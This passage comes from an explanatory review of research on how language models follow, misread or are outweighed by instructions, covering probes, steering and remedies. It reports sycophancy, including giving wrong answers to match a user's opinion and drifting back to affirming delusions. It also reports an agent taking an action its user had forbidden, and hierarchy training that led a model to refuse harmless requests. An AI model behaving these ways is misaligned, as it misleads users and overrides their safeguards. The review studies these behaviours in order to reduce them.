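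The wording of the instruction could make a large difference. When asked for the opposite of the true sentiment of financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true sentiment an average of 57% of the time across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures imply that it gave the true sentiment for more than 80% of the texts with one wording and fewer than 10% with another. The model could therefore follow the instruction, but these results don't show whether, with the less successful wording, it failed to represent the instruction or represented it but was influenced more by something else. The models also had reasoning switched off, so on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks they had to work out the right answer and switch to another in a single step.

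### How researchers train and check a probe

To look for an instruction inside a model, researchers usually train a probe. They run the model on many prompts, record the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and label each prompt, for example by whether it contains a ban. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the activations, along with a constant b, so that

P(prompt contains a ban) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

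where h is the list of activations and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The model itself does not change.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, usually about (3, 1) for prompts with a ban and (1, 1) for those without. A probe with weights of 2 and 0 and a constant of −4 would give totals of +2 and −2, which correspond to an 88% and a 12% probability that the prompt contains a ban. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, which gives a probe many more ways to find a difference.

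*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, compares probes with methods for decoding brain scans. Researchers can record every activation in a language model exactly, whereas each point in a brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

A probe's high score means little without checks. Researchers test the probe on prompts left out of its training data, and they retrain it with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. They also compare it with a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt. If every prompt with a ban contains "don't", a simple word search will do as well as the probe, and the probe's success is not evidence of how the model represents bans. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a probe detects the format of a task rather than how the model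 reasons about it.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem from its activations before it replied. They compared the probe with predictions based on the problem's text, scoring each method by how often it ranked a problem the model solved above one it failed, so chance is 0.5. For a small Qwen mathematics model, the probe scored 0.84, a classifier based on the problem's words scored 0.64, and the problem's length scored 0.61.

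The probe became less accurate when models reasoned for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's score fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, although the model solved more problems. One likely reason is that the outcome then depends more on steps the model hasn't written yet. Probing only the prompt may therefore reveal less about reasoning models than about older chat models.

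### Signs of compliance before the reply

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict whether a model's reply would follow an instruction before the model started writing. The probes worked on tasks that were not in their training data, but were close to chance on new types of instruction. For example, a probe trained on emails and essays with a required keyword might also work for poems with a required keyword, but would be little use when the instruction was to write three bullet points.

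This is weak support for saying that a model "knows" it will comply. If its activations contained a general signal of compliance, the signal should carry over from instructions about keywords to instructions about bullet points. Heo and colleagues found that the probe's signal was closely tied to how the prompt was phrased, so the probe may have been detecting phrasings that the model usually handles well. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had found improved compliance a little, so the signal was at least somewhat relevant to the model's behavior.

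### What a model stores at the end of an instruction

Predicting whether a model will comply with an instruction is different from finding a representation of the instruction inside the model. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They used pairs of instructions that could apply to the same word, such as giving the comparative of "cold" ("colder") or its antonym ("hot").

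The researchers first ran the model on the full prompt, an instruction followed by a word, and saved its activations at the punctuation mark that ended the instruction. They then gave the model the same word with a meaningless token in place of the instruction, and copied the saved activations onto that token. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next words. The copied activations therefore held usable information about what to do with a word, and the model had computed them before it reached the word.

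Copying from two layers at once often improved the answer's score by more than the two layers' separate effects added together. In a hypothetical case, copying from either layer alone might raise the score by 0.1, while copying from both raises it by 0.4. Researchers who change only one layer at a time in other experiments could therefore wrongly conclude that neither layer matters much.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a probe to identify the task each one described. The probe was right more than 98% of the time. This fits the idea that different wordings lead to a shared representation of the task. But requests for an antonym also tend to share words such as "opposite", so a classifier given only the text might have done nearly as well. The copying experiment is better evidence because it shows that the activations affect the answer.

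The probe worked on base models too, so models can distinguish between these instructions before any training as assistants. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that instruction tuning adds the ability to use this stored information to select how the word is processed. They based this on tracing which attention heads were active in the smaller models. The heads behaved similarly across tasks in the early layers but differently in the later ones.

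If this holds more widely, a base model that ignores a request may still represent the instruction. But these were simple tasks with short answers, and each prompt put the whole instruction before the word. A request such as "summarize this for my boss, who hates jargon, and leave out anything that could embarrass the sales team" has no single point where the instruction ends and the material begins.

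### Which side is about to win a conflict

Conflicting instructions also help separate the explanations, because each instruction can first be tested alone. For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose. All eight models followed the individual requirements at least 94% of the time, so difficulty cannot explain how widely they differed when the system message conflicted with the user's request. The share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

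They then trained probes on Llama's activations at the last token before its reply. The best one predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes so that chance was 50%. A classifier given only which requirements were in conflict, which side had made each one and how each message was phrased reached 80%. Shuffling the labels reduced the probe's accuracy to about 49%. The best probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5 7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b.

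These are good checks, but the result is less surprising than it looks because, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. The probe shows that Llama's choice is largely settled before it writes the first word, but not that the model represents the system message as having more authority.

To test whether the signal affects the choice, the researchers added a vector to Llama's activations while it replied, using four of the conflicts. When the vector was the average of the directions found by four probes, one for each conflict, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent replies. This suggests that Llama had usually still represented the system message's instruction but given more weight to the conflicting one.

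The evidence is stronger for some conflicts than for others. When the conflict was between two kinds of list or two opening words, the method worked whichever option was in the system message. When it was over JSON or verb tense, the method worked with one option in the system message and almost never with the other, so the vector may only have pushed the model toward one format, regardless of who had asked for it.

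### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A user's opinion can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied science questions that a model answered correctly when no opinion was given but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters.

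In Llama 3.1 8B, no answer stood out until layer 17. From then on, the right option became much more likely when the user had given no opinion, and the user's option became more likely when they had. To find the layer where the opinion first mattered, Chen and colleagues copied activations from the prompt without an opinion into the prompt with one. Copying them at the last position in the prompt began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, several layers before any answer stood out.

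A control experiment supports this order of events. Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two options instead of adding an opinion, which moved the right answer from D to B. Copying the original activations into this version had almost no effect before layer 17. The earlier effect therefore came from the opinion, not from a change of letter.

They traced the user's opinion to a small set of early attention heads. Probes could decode that opinion from these heads, but not the right answer. Switching a few of them off removed most of Llama's sycophantic answers while barely reducing its accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

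This casts doubt on a common picture of sycophancy, in which a model finds the right answer and then hides it to please the user. On these questions, the opinion seems to have changed which answer the later heads retrieved. But the right answer could still have been present in a form the method doesn't detect, and the study included only questions on which the opinion had changed the model's answer.

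The same early heads carried the user's opinion when the question had no lettered options, when the user described the answer without naming it, and when the user proposed a different answer after the model had replied. But the effect of "Are you sure?", which proposes no answer, depended on other heads that suppressed the model's original answer. Deference and some kinds of capitulation may therefore share a mechanism, which seems to depend on whether the user suggests an answer rather than on whether the model has already given one.

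### Three kinds of agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that sycophancy takes several internal forms that are hard to tell apart in the text. They tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with system messages that described different personalities. One personality agreed out of warmth, another flattered people to win approval, and a third agreed in order to avoid conflict. A neutral version served as a comparison.

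A model judge that saw only the replies picked the right one of five categories 57.8% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 20%. It recognized 72.0% of the flattering replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones. Probes, by contrast, separated the personalities perfectly from layer 14 onward. That was the earliest layer tested, so the separation may have begun sooner.

The comparison is unfair because the judge had to infer the personality from a reply, while the probe used activations from a model that had just processed a description of it. The probe may have been perfectly accurate simply because the activations still contained traces of the system message.

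Jain and colleagues therefore ran a version with no personality descriptions, in which the situations were meant to encourage each kind of agreement. A probe still identified the kind of agreement 96.7% of the time at layer 18. But a situation that encourages flattery is worded differently from one that threatens an argument, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting those differences in wording.

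They also found that Gemma's activations in the neutral version were usually closest to those of the conflict-avoiding personality. They suggest that training teaches models to avoid conflict more than to seek approval. A simpler possibility is that the description of that personality changed Gemma's activations least.

Adding the directions associated with each personality to the neutral version reproduced 98% of the shift toward flattery, 86% of the shift toward warmth and 40% of the shift toward avoiding conflict. Removing them from the sycophantic versions changed the output by less than 7%. The directions can therefore produce much of the behavior but aren't necessary for it. The experiments used only one model and are better evidence that prompts can induce several styles of agreement than that models have three hidden motives for agreeing.

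### Information that is present but has no effect

The main objection to probing is that information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. A probe might detect that a request is in capital letters, for example, even if the model would have answered a lower-case version the same way. Ramnauth and Scassellati's classifier likewise found a forbidden concept in the activations of a model that was successfully avoiding it.

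Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that, on the four conflicts they used for steering, adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes at layer 12 barely changed them. Compliance with the system message rose only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and the model produced refusals and repetitive text. A researcher who chose directions by probe accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong one.

To answer the objection, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. Adding a signal shows what it can do, but adding too much may cause behavior the model would never produce in normal use. Removing a signal tests whether the behavior depends on it, although the behavior may survive if the model has the same information elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' results on Llama are convincing because they combine several methods. The heads carried the opinion, restoring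 their normal output brought back the right answer, and switching them off made the model much less sycophantic.

The clearest demonstration of an instruction being outweighed comes from robots. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict both a robot's movements and what its camera will see. Suppose such a robot faces a red cup and a green cup and always picks up the green one, whatever the instruction. Ji and colleagues treat the model's representation of each cup as a sum of the cup's appearance (R or G), a signal P if training favors that cup, and a signal I if the instruction names it.

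| Instruction | Red cup | Green cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the red cup | R + I | G + P |
| Pick up the green cup | R | G + P + I |

Subtracting the green cup's representation from the red cup's gives R − G − P + I under the first instruction and R − G − P − I under the second. The appearances and P are the same in both, so half the difference between the two results is I. The researchers can therefore measure the instruction's signal even when the robot does not follow the instruction.

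They then strengthened this signal without retraining the model. In simulated tasks in which the robot had to pick up a particular object, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. The model must already have represented the instruction, because otherwise there would have been no signal to strengthen. Moving the signal associated with training to the object named in the instruction raised success to 50.8%.

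These are not chat models, and the OLMo 2 results suggest that language models may not combine signals by simple addition. But in Rana's experiment with forbidden words, many bans similarly failed because their effect was too weak.

### Whether a model understands a request

There is now good evidence that after a small model reads an instruction for a simple task, its activations contain information about which task to perform, and that this information helps produce the answer. There is also good evidence that a user's opinion can enter through particular components of a model and change the answer that later components retrieve. These findings make it hard to argue that models respond only to surface features of a prompt.

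To understand a request, a model must also grasp what the person making it means. Someone who says "don't mention the price" may want to keep it from a customer, and the model would have to see why "it costs about as much as a new car" is then also unacceptable. A probe that detects the ban cannot show whether the model understands this purpose, because it would give the same result for a model that only avoids the word "price" and the dollar sign.

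The large Qwen model could reverse its usual answers on request, which requires more than recognizing a familiar task. Comparisons with people also provide some of the best evidence that models understand. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people did very well on a difficult comprehension test when they could look back at the text, but their accuracy fell below GPT-4's when the experiment made rereading harder. A language model can draw on its whole prompt at every step, so a fair comparison has to account for memory.

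The strongest evidence that models don't represent what a request means is that they apply instructions unevenly. A model may follow one phrasing of "give the opposite sentiment" and ignore another, which a person who understood the instruction would not usually do. But failing to follow a request doesn't prove a lack of understanding. If the instruction was present in the model's computation but outweighed by other influences, the model represented at least part of what the user asked.

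Misreading is the hardest explanation to test by examining a model's internal representations. Researchers choose a probe's labels, so a probe for "don't mention the price" can detect the category they defined but can't show that the model's own category has different boundaries. Behavior is often more informative. For example, the robot model π0.5 apparently treated excluded objects as the ones to pick up.

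A researcher could test the summary the same way, using reports that give the price in dollars, compare it with the price of a car, or say only that the pump is cheaper than its rivals. A model that omits only the dollar figure has treated the instruction as a ban on numbers. A model that omits all three has come closer to what a user hiding the price from a customer would want, though it might annoy a user who only wanted to keep the exact figure confidential.

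## Which remedies work

A user who gets a bad reply can only change the conversation, for example by rewording the request or starting a new chat. The company that deploys the model can also write the system message and check replies before anyone sees them. The company that built the model can change its activations or its training. Researchers have tested all these kinds of remedy, and most help, but several made at least one model worse.

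### Asking instead of telling

The simplest way for a user to avoid sycophancy is not to state an opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much this helps. GPT-5 wrote 40 yes/no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. It turned each question into ten statements that made or denied the same claim, ranging from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version ten times. Two model judges scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults.

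Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded sure. Dubois and colleagues put the gap at 24 percentage points. That figure is hard to interpret because it would be 3.6 points on a 15-point scale, but the median score across all the experiments was only 1.

They then left the users' statements as they were and tested instructions in the system message. One told the model to reply "without being sycophantic". Another told it to repeat the statement as a question and answer that. In a third version, a separate model wrote the question and passed it on. The researchers estimated each effect in log-odds, so two estimates can be compared by calculating

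change in odds = exp(estimate with remedy − estimate without)

| Remedy | Estimate | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to no remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 | 100% |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 54% |
| Same model rewrites the statement as a question | 0.16 | 38% |
| Separate model rewrites it | −0.55 | 19% |

The plain instruction roughly halved the odds, and both kinds of rewriting lowered them more. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered them by only about a fifth.

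Part of rewriting's advantage is almost automatic when a separate model does the rewriting, because the model that answers gets no sign that the user has an opinion and so can't flatter the user by agreeing with it. The scores also depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 1.44 higher than GPT-5 on the same log-odds scale, a difference nearly as large as the reduction from the best remedy (1.68). The analysis adjusted for this difference, so it doesn't explain the ranking of the remedies, but it makes the absolute scores less meaningful.

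The experiment could not show whether rewriting makes replies more accurate, because the questions had no correct answers. It also covered only single messages. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users meant or remove reassurance they needed, particularly in conversations about mental health. They suggest exempting situations where people explicitly want support.

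Users can get most of the benefit without any software. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for the public, recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true".

### Considering the opposite

Sometimes the user's opinion has to stay in the conversation, perhaps because the user has already given it. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested a remedy that keeps the opinion but makes the model consider what it would have said if the user had held the opposite view.

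Their measure of sycophancy uses the same idea. They ask a model a debatable question twice, once followed by "It is certainly the case" and once by "It is certainly not the case". Neither sentence contains any evidence, so a change of answer must come from the user's stated view. Over a set of questions, the score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a push toward yes ÷ share of "yes" after a push toward no)

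If a model says yes 60% of the time after the first push and 20% after the second, S is log₁₀(3), or 0.48. A score of zero means the pushes made no overall difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

This measure needs no correct answers and no model judge, but its size can mislead. Counting "no" instead of "yes" in the same example gives 80% and 40%, for a score of only 0.30. Scores can become very large when the second share is zero, because Bhalla and Gligorić add a millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 on one test with 500 questions, which is possible only if it never chose the option the user had called certainly wrong. The sign of S and large changes in it are more informative than comparisons between high scores.

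The researchers tested six models and tried two remedies. One was a plain instruction not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. It helped some models moderately, did least when the user sounded most certain, and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The other added ten worked examples that took the model through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's remark suggests, and give an answer.
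2. Give the answer it would reach if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

This brought most scores close to zero. Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user said something was probably the case, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user was certain. Gemma 3 4B improved but still scored 0.37 at the highest level of certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, contradicted them more. Its score of −0.37 means it answered yes about 2.4 times as often when the user was certain the answer was no as when the user was certain it was yes.

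The opposite assumption itself may not explain the improvement. With the plain instruction, the models could produce only one token, while the five steps gave them room to reason. They also had ten examples to imitate. A comparison with five neutral reasoning steps would show how much the second step adds. The extra text makes every reply slower and more expensive.

Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 real evidence for or against a claim while it used the five steps, and found, encouragingly, that it still took the evidence into account. They ran this check on only one model, and Haiku's results suggest that others might not do as well.

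### One request, reworded both ways

Suppose someone is deciding what to do with their spare income. (The example is invented.)

| Version | What the user writes |
| --- | --- |
| Original | I'm certain I should pay off my student loan before I start saving for retirement. |
| As a question | Should someone pay off a student loan before saving for retirement? |
| With the opposite assumption | I think I should pay off my student loan before I start saving for retirement. Work out what you would tell me if I thought the opposite, and if I had given no opinion. Then give me your answer. |

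The question leaves out the user's opinion, so the model has nothing to agree with, but it also leaves out the user's circumstances. If the loan charges 2% interest and the user's employer matches pension contributions, saving first may be much better, and a general answer won't take that into account. The user should add those facts to the question and leave out only "I'm certain".

The longer version keeps the opinion and the personal details. If the model writes that it would recommend paying off the loan to someone who favors that and saving to someone who favors saving, the text shows that it was following the user's opinion, and it has a reason to look at the interest rate and the employer's contribution. This version is shorter and easier to type than the one Bhalla and Gligorić tested, but it has no worked examples, so it may not work as well.

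### When a plain instruction is enough

Plain instructions did much better in other tests. In October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech found in a simulation that a simple instruction sharply reduced replies that reinforced delusions. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports a similar result for common misconceptions. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to be truthful lowered its sycophancy rate from 9.6% to 2.1% over 437 scenarios. A more elaborate system that adjusts the model's behavior lowered the rate to 1.4%, which is about three fewer sycophantic replies than with the simple instruction.

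The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. When a user believes a common myth or says that a television presenter is sending them secret messages, an accurate answer also contradicts the user. "Be truthful" also gives the model a goal. In SWAY, the questions had no agreed answer, and the instruction only specified what to avoid. A model could comply by ignoring the user's view or by favoring the opposite one, and with a one-word answer it couldn't explain that both sides have a point.

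The studies also differ in their models and measures. One test counts a reply as a success if it stops endorsing a delusion, even if the user still influences the model somewhat, whereas SWAY counts any consistent shift between its paired prompts. The plain instruction also helped in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, so SWAY's finding that such an instruction can backfire is the exception. A developer can reasonably start with a plain instruction but should test it on the model in question.

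An instruction may also lose its effect as a conversation continues. Tests of how models respond to delusions often run for many messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for instance, uses 12-turn conversations in which a simulated user's beliefs gradually become more extreme. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told models to be honest partway through conversations like these. The models pushed back at first but returned to affirming the user within a few turns. They correctly criticized the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they did not lack the knowledge to do so.

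Luthra suspects that the models were following the pattern of their own earlier replies. That would fit the experiments with scripted contrary examples, but the study was small, mostly covered Claude Haiku 5.5, and did not test this explanation. If the explanation is right, an honesty instruction should work better at the start of a conversation, before there are agreeable replies to imitate.

### Declaring which source takes precedence

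Developers can also tell a model what to do when its sources conflict. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested this with agents that received a saved note about the user and a "skill", a file describing the developer's procedure for a task. In one scenario, the note records that the user deploys software to one address, the skill requires another, and the user asks only to start the deployment. The ordinary prompt doesn't specify which source matters more. Pandey then added a sentence to the system message saying that in any conflict the skill "MUST take absolute and total precedence".

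The table shows how often each model followed the skill before and after this change, as a percentage of the runs with a clear winner.

| Conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 52 → 41 | 81 → 87 | 88 → 100 |
| Format | 39 → 65 | 32 → 83 | 87 → 97 |
| Procedure | 48 → 36 | 84 → 92 | 94 → 100 |
| Permission | 77 → 92 | 97 → 97 | 28 → 90 |

The sentence clearly worked for Llama 70B on format, where the model had previously favored the user's preferred style. It failed for Llama 8B on facts and procedures, but it may not have made matters worse. Each figure comes from 13 scenarios run up to three times, and the margins of error for 52% and 41% overlap widely (35–68% and 26–58%). The real uncertainty is greater, because those margins were calculated as if repeated runs of one scenario were separate scenarios.

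Moving the text helped the small model more. In the runs above, the saved note came last, just before the task. When Pandey put the skill last instead, without the extra sentence, Llama 8B followed it in 69% of conflicts over facts and 76% of conflicts over procedure. But the same move made both Llama models follow the skill less often on format, and Pandey could not explain why. The study did not test the new order together with the extra sentence.

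The most worrying result came from scenarios about permission, in which the user had forbidden something the skill required, such as emailing clients after 5 p.m. gpt-oss-20b took the forbidden action 28% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it. A developer who adds such a sentence to settle disagreements about server addresses might unintentionally remove the user's safeguards. With the sentence, the model also stopped to ask less often, in 11 of the 53 replies that contained any text, compared with 31 of 79 without it.

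A narrower rule might avoid this, for example by letting the skill determine facts and formats but never override a user's prohibition. But models can fail to apply longer rankings correctly. Pandey cites ManyIH-Bench, which tests models on up to 12 levels of priority. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39.5% of the benchmark's tasks, although it scores above 99% on tests with two levels.

### Revising and checking the reply

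A developer can have the model correct its first reply, a method Elder and colleagues call instruction boosting. In the simplest version, a model acting as judge lists the instructions that a draft breaks, and the original model rewrites the draft. In the version that worked best, the model writes five revisions, the judge estimates how many instructions each one follows, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

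With ten instructions per request, this raised the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed from 66% to 70%. The largest gain for any model was seven percentage points, with two instructions. These gains are small for a method that requires five rewrites and five evaluations. The judge limited the gain because it was right about whether a reply followed an instruction only 73% of the time. Replacing the judge with programs that checked each instruction exactly raised the share to 75%, roughly doubling the gain.

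Revising a draft worked better than writing five new ones and choosing the best. Explaining to the model how it had broken each instruction slightly reduced the improvement. Revision also caused up to seven of the 538 replies to stop addressing the user's question, a failure the instruction checks alone would have missed.

Elder and colleagues also offer developers a way to spot problems before adding another instruction. They give a model two instructions at a time and count how often it breaks at least one. They then add up the counts for all pairs in a prompt and divide by the number of instructions. The average result rises from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. The extra pairs alone explain this rise almost exactly, since each instruction can now clash with nine others instead of one (9 × 0.24 = 2.16). The average pair is therefore no harder to satisfy in a longer prompt.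 A high count for a pair doesn't always mean the instructions clash, since one of them may be difficult by itself.

For requirements that a program can check, such as valid JSON or a word limit, the developer can simply reject a bad reply and ask for another. If each attempt has a probability p of passing and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one of n attempts passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

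If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time. But a 70% pass rate can also mean that the model always succeeds on seven requests out of ten and always fails on the other three, so retrying doesn't help. Real models fall somewhere in between, so developers should measure how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. Blocking forbidden words during generation avoids the retries but can cause a different mistake.

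Since a program can pass a reply that says nothing useful, the developer also needs some check that the reply answers the question.

### Steering a model toward an instruction

Anyone who can read and change a model's activations has another option. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, turned individual instructions into vectors. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. Subtracting the activations of one prompt from those of the other and averaging over many pairs gave a direction u, which they scaled to length 1. For a new prompt with activations h, they calculated

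new activations = h + (z − h · u) × u

where z is the average value of h · u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z is 5 and the new prompt scores 2, the method adds 3 units in the direction of the instruction. A prompt that already scores 5 stays the same, which keeps the method from pushing too hard.

On formatting tasks with no written instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% across four small models, which shows that the steering vectors carried information about the instruction. Writing the instruction in the prompt worked much better, giving 60% to 90% compliance. Adding steering to a written instruction noticeably improved compliance further in two of the four models.

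More recent experiments have found larger effects in narrower tests. In a 2026 experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to follow the system message, but they tested only four conflicts. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) notes in its survey of remedies that researchers have also used steering against sycophancy.

Steering does not require retraining, but someone has to make a vector for each kind of instruction, choose a layer, and check that the replies are still good. Users of a closed model cannot use steering.

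### Training on conflicts and against sycophancy

Training can produce much larger changes, because the model can practice exactly what it does badly. The robot model that rarely obeyed negated instructions learned to obey most of them after such training. Training chat models on many wordings of each task has helped much less. For conflicting instructions, the main example is still OpenAI's 2024 work training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a hierarchy of instructions, which also made the model ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

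An early attempt to train against sycophancy used artificial examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes Google models that agreed with users about obviously wrong sums, even though they could identify the errors. Training on the artificial examples made the models less likely to repeat the user's opinion. It worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model could not identify as true or false. This is probably because such claims can only teach the model to agree less often, rather than to agree only when a claim is true.

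Later methods change the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* uses a probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and lowers the scores of replies where it finds them, which reduced sycophancy in several open models. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) divide the reward into five parts, which reward a model for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the given context, keeping its position consistent, not agreeing too readily, and being factually correct. They train with GRPO, which generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

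Mohsin and colleagues found less sycophancy on every measure in all five models they trained. The rate fell by as much as 17 percentage points on a test that was not part of the training, in which the user suggests an answer in advance. Separate rewards make sense because a single penalty for agreement would penalize a model for agreeing with a user who is right as much as for giving in to pressure.

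### What a model can lose

Penalizing every agreeing reply equally can offset raters' bias toward agreement, but it also makes the model less likely to agree when the user is right. In the example about the moons of Mars, that bias gave the agreeing reply an advantage of 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from the reward for every agreeing reply would cancel the bias when the user is wrong. Suppose the user correctly says that Mars has two moons, and the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing are equal before the penalty. Under the formula for preference training with β = 0.1, the penalty divides the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so a model that would have agreed 90% of the time agrees only 55% of the time. In practice, a reward for accuracy would offset some of this drop, but only where the reward model can identify the correct answer.

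Training a model to be less sycophantic may also make it less likely to accept valid corrections, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests. A developer can check for this by including valid corrections in the test, such as a user quoting the relevant line of a contract. If the model accepts fewer of them after training, some of the apparent improvement is a general resistance to correction.

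Loss of warmth is harder to measure. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This doesn't prove that making a model less sycophantic must make it colder, since a model can tell a grieving user that their anger is understandable and still say that the hospital probably made no mistake. But a judge that penalizes "validation" may mark down both halves of that reply, so developers who train on such scores should check separately whether people who need comfort still get it.
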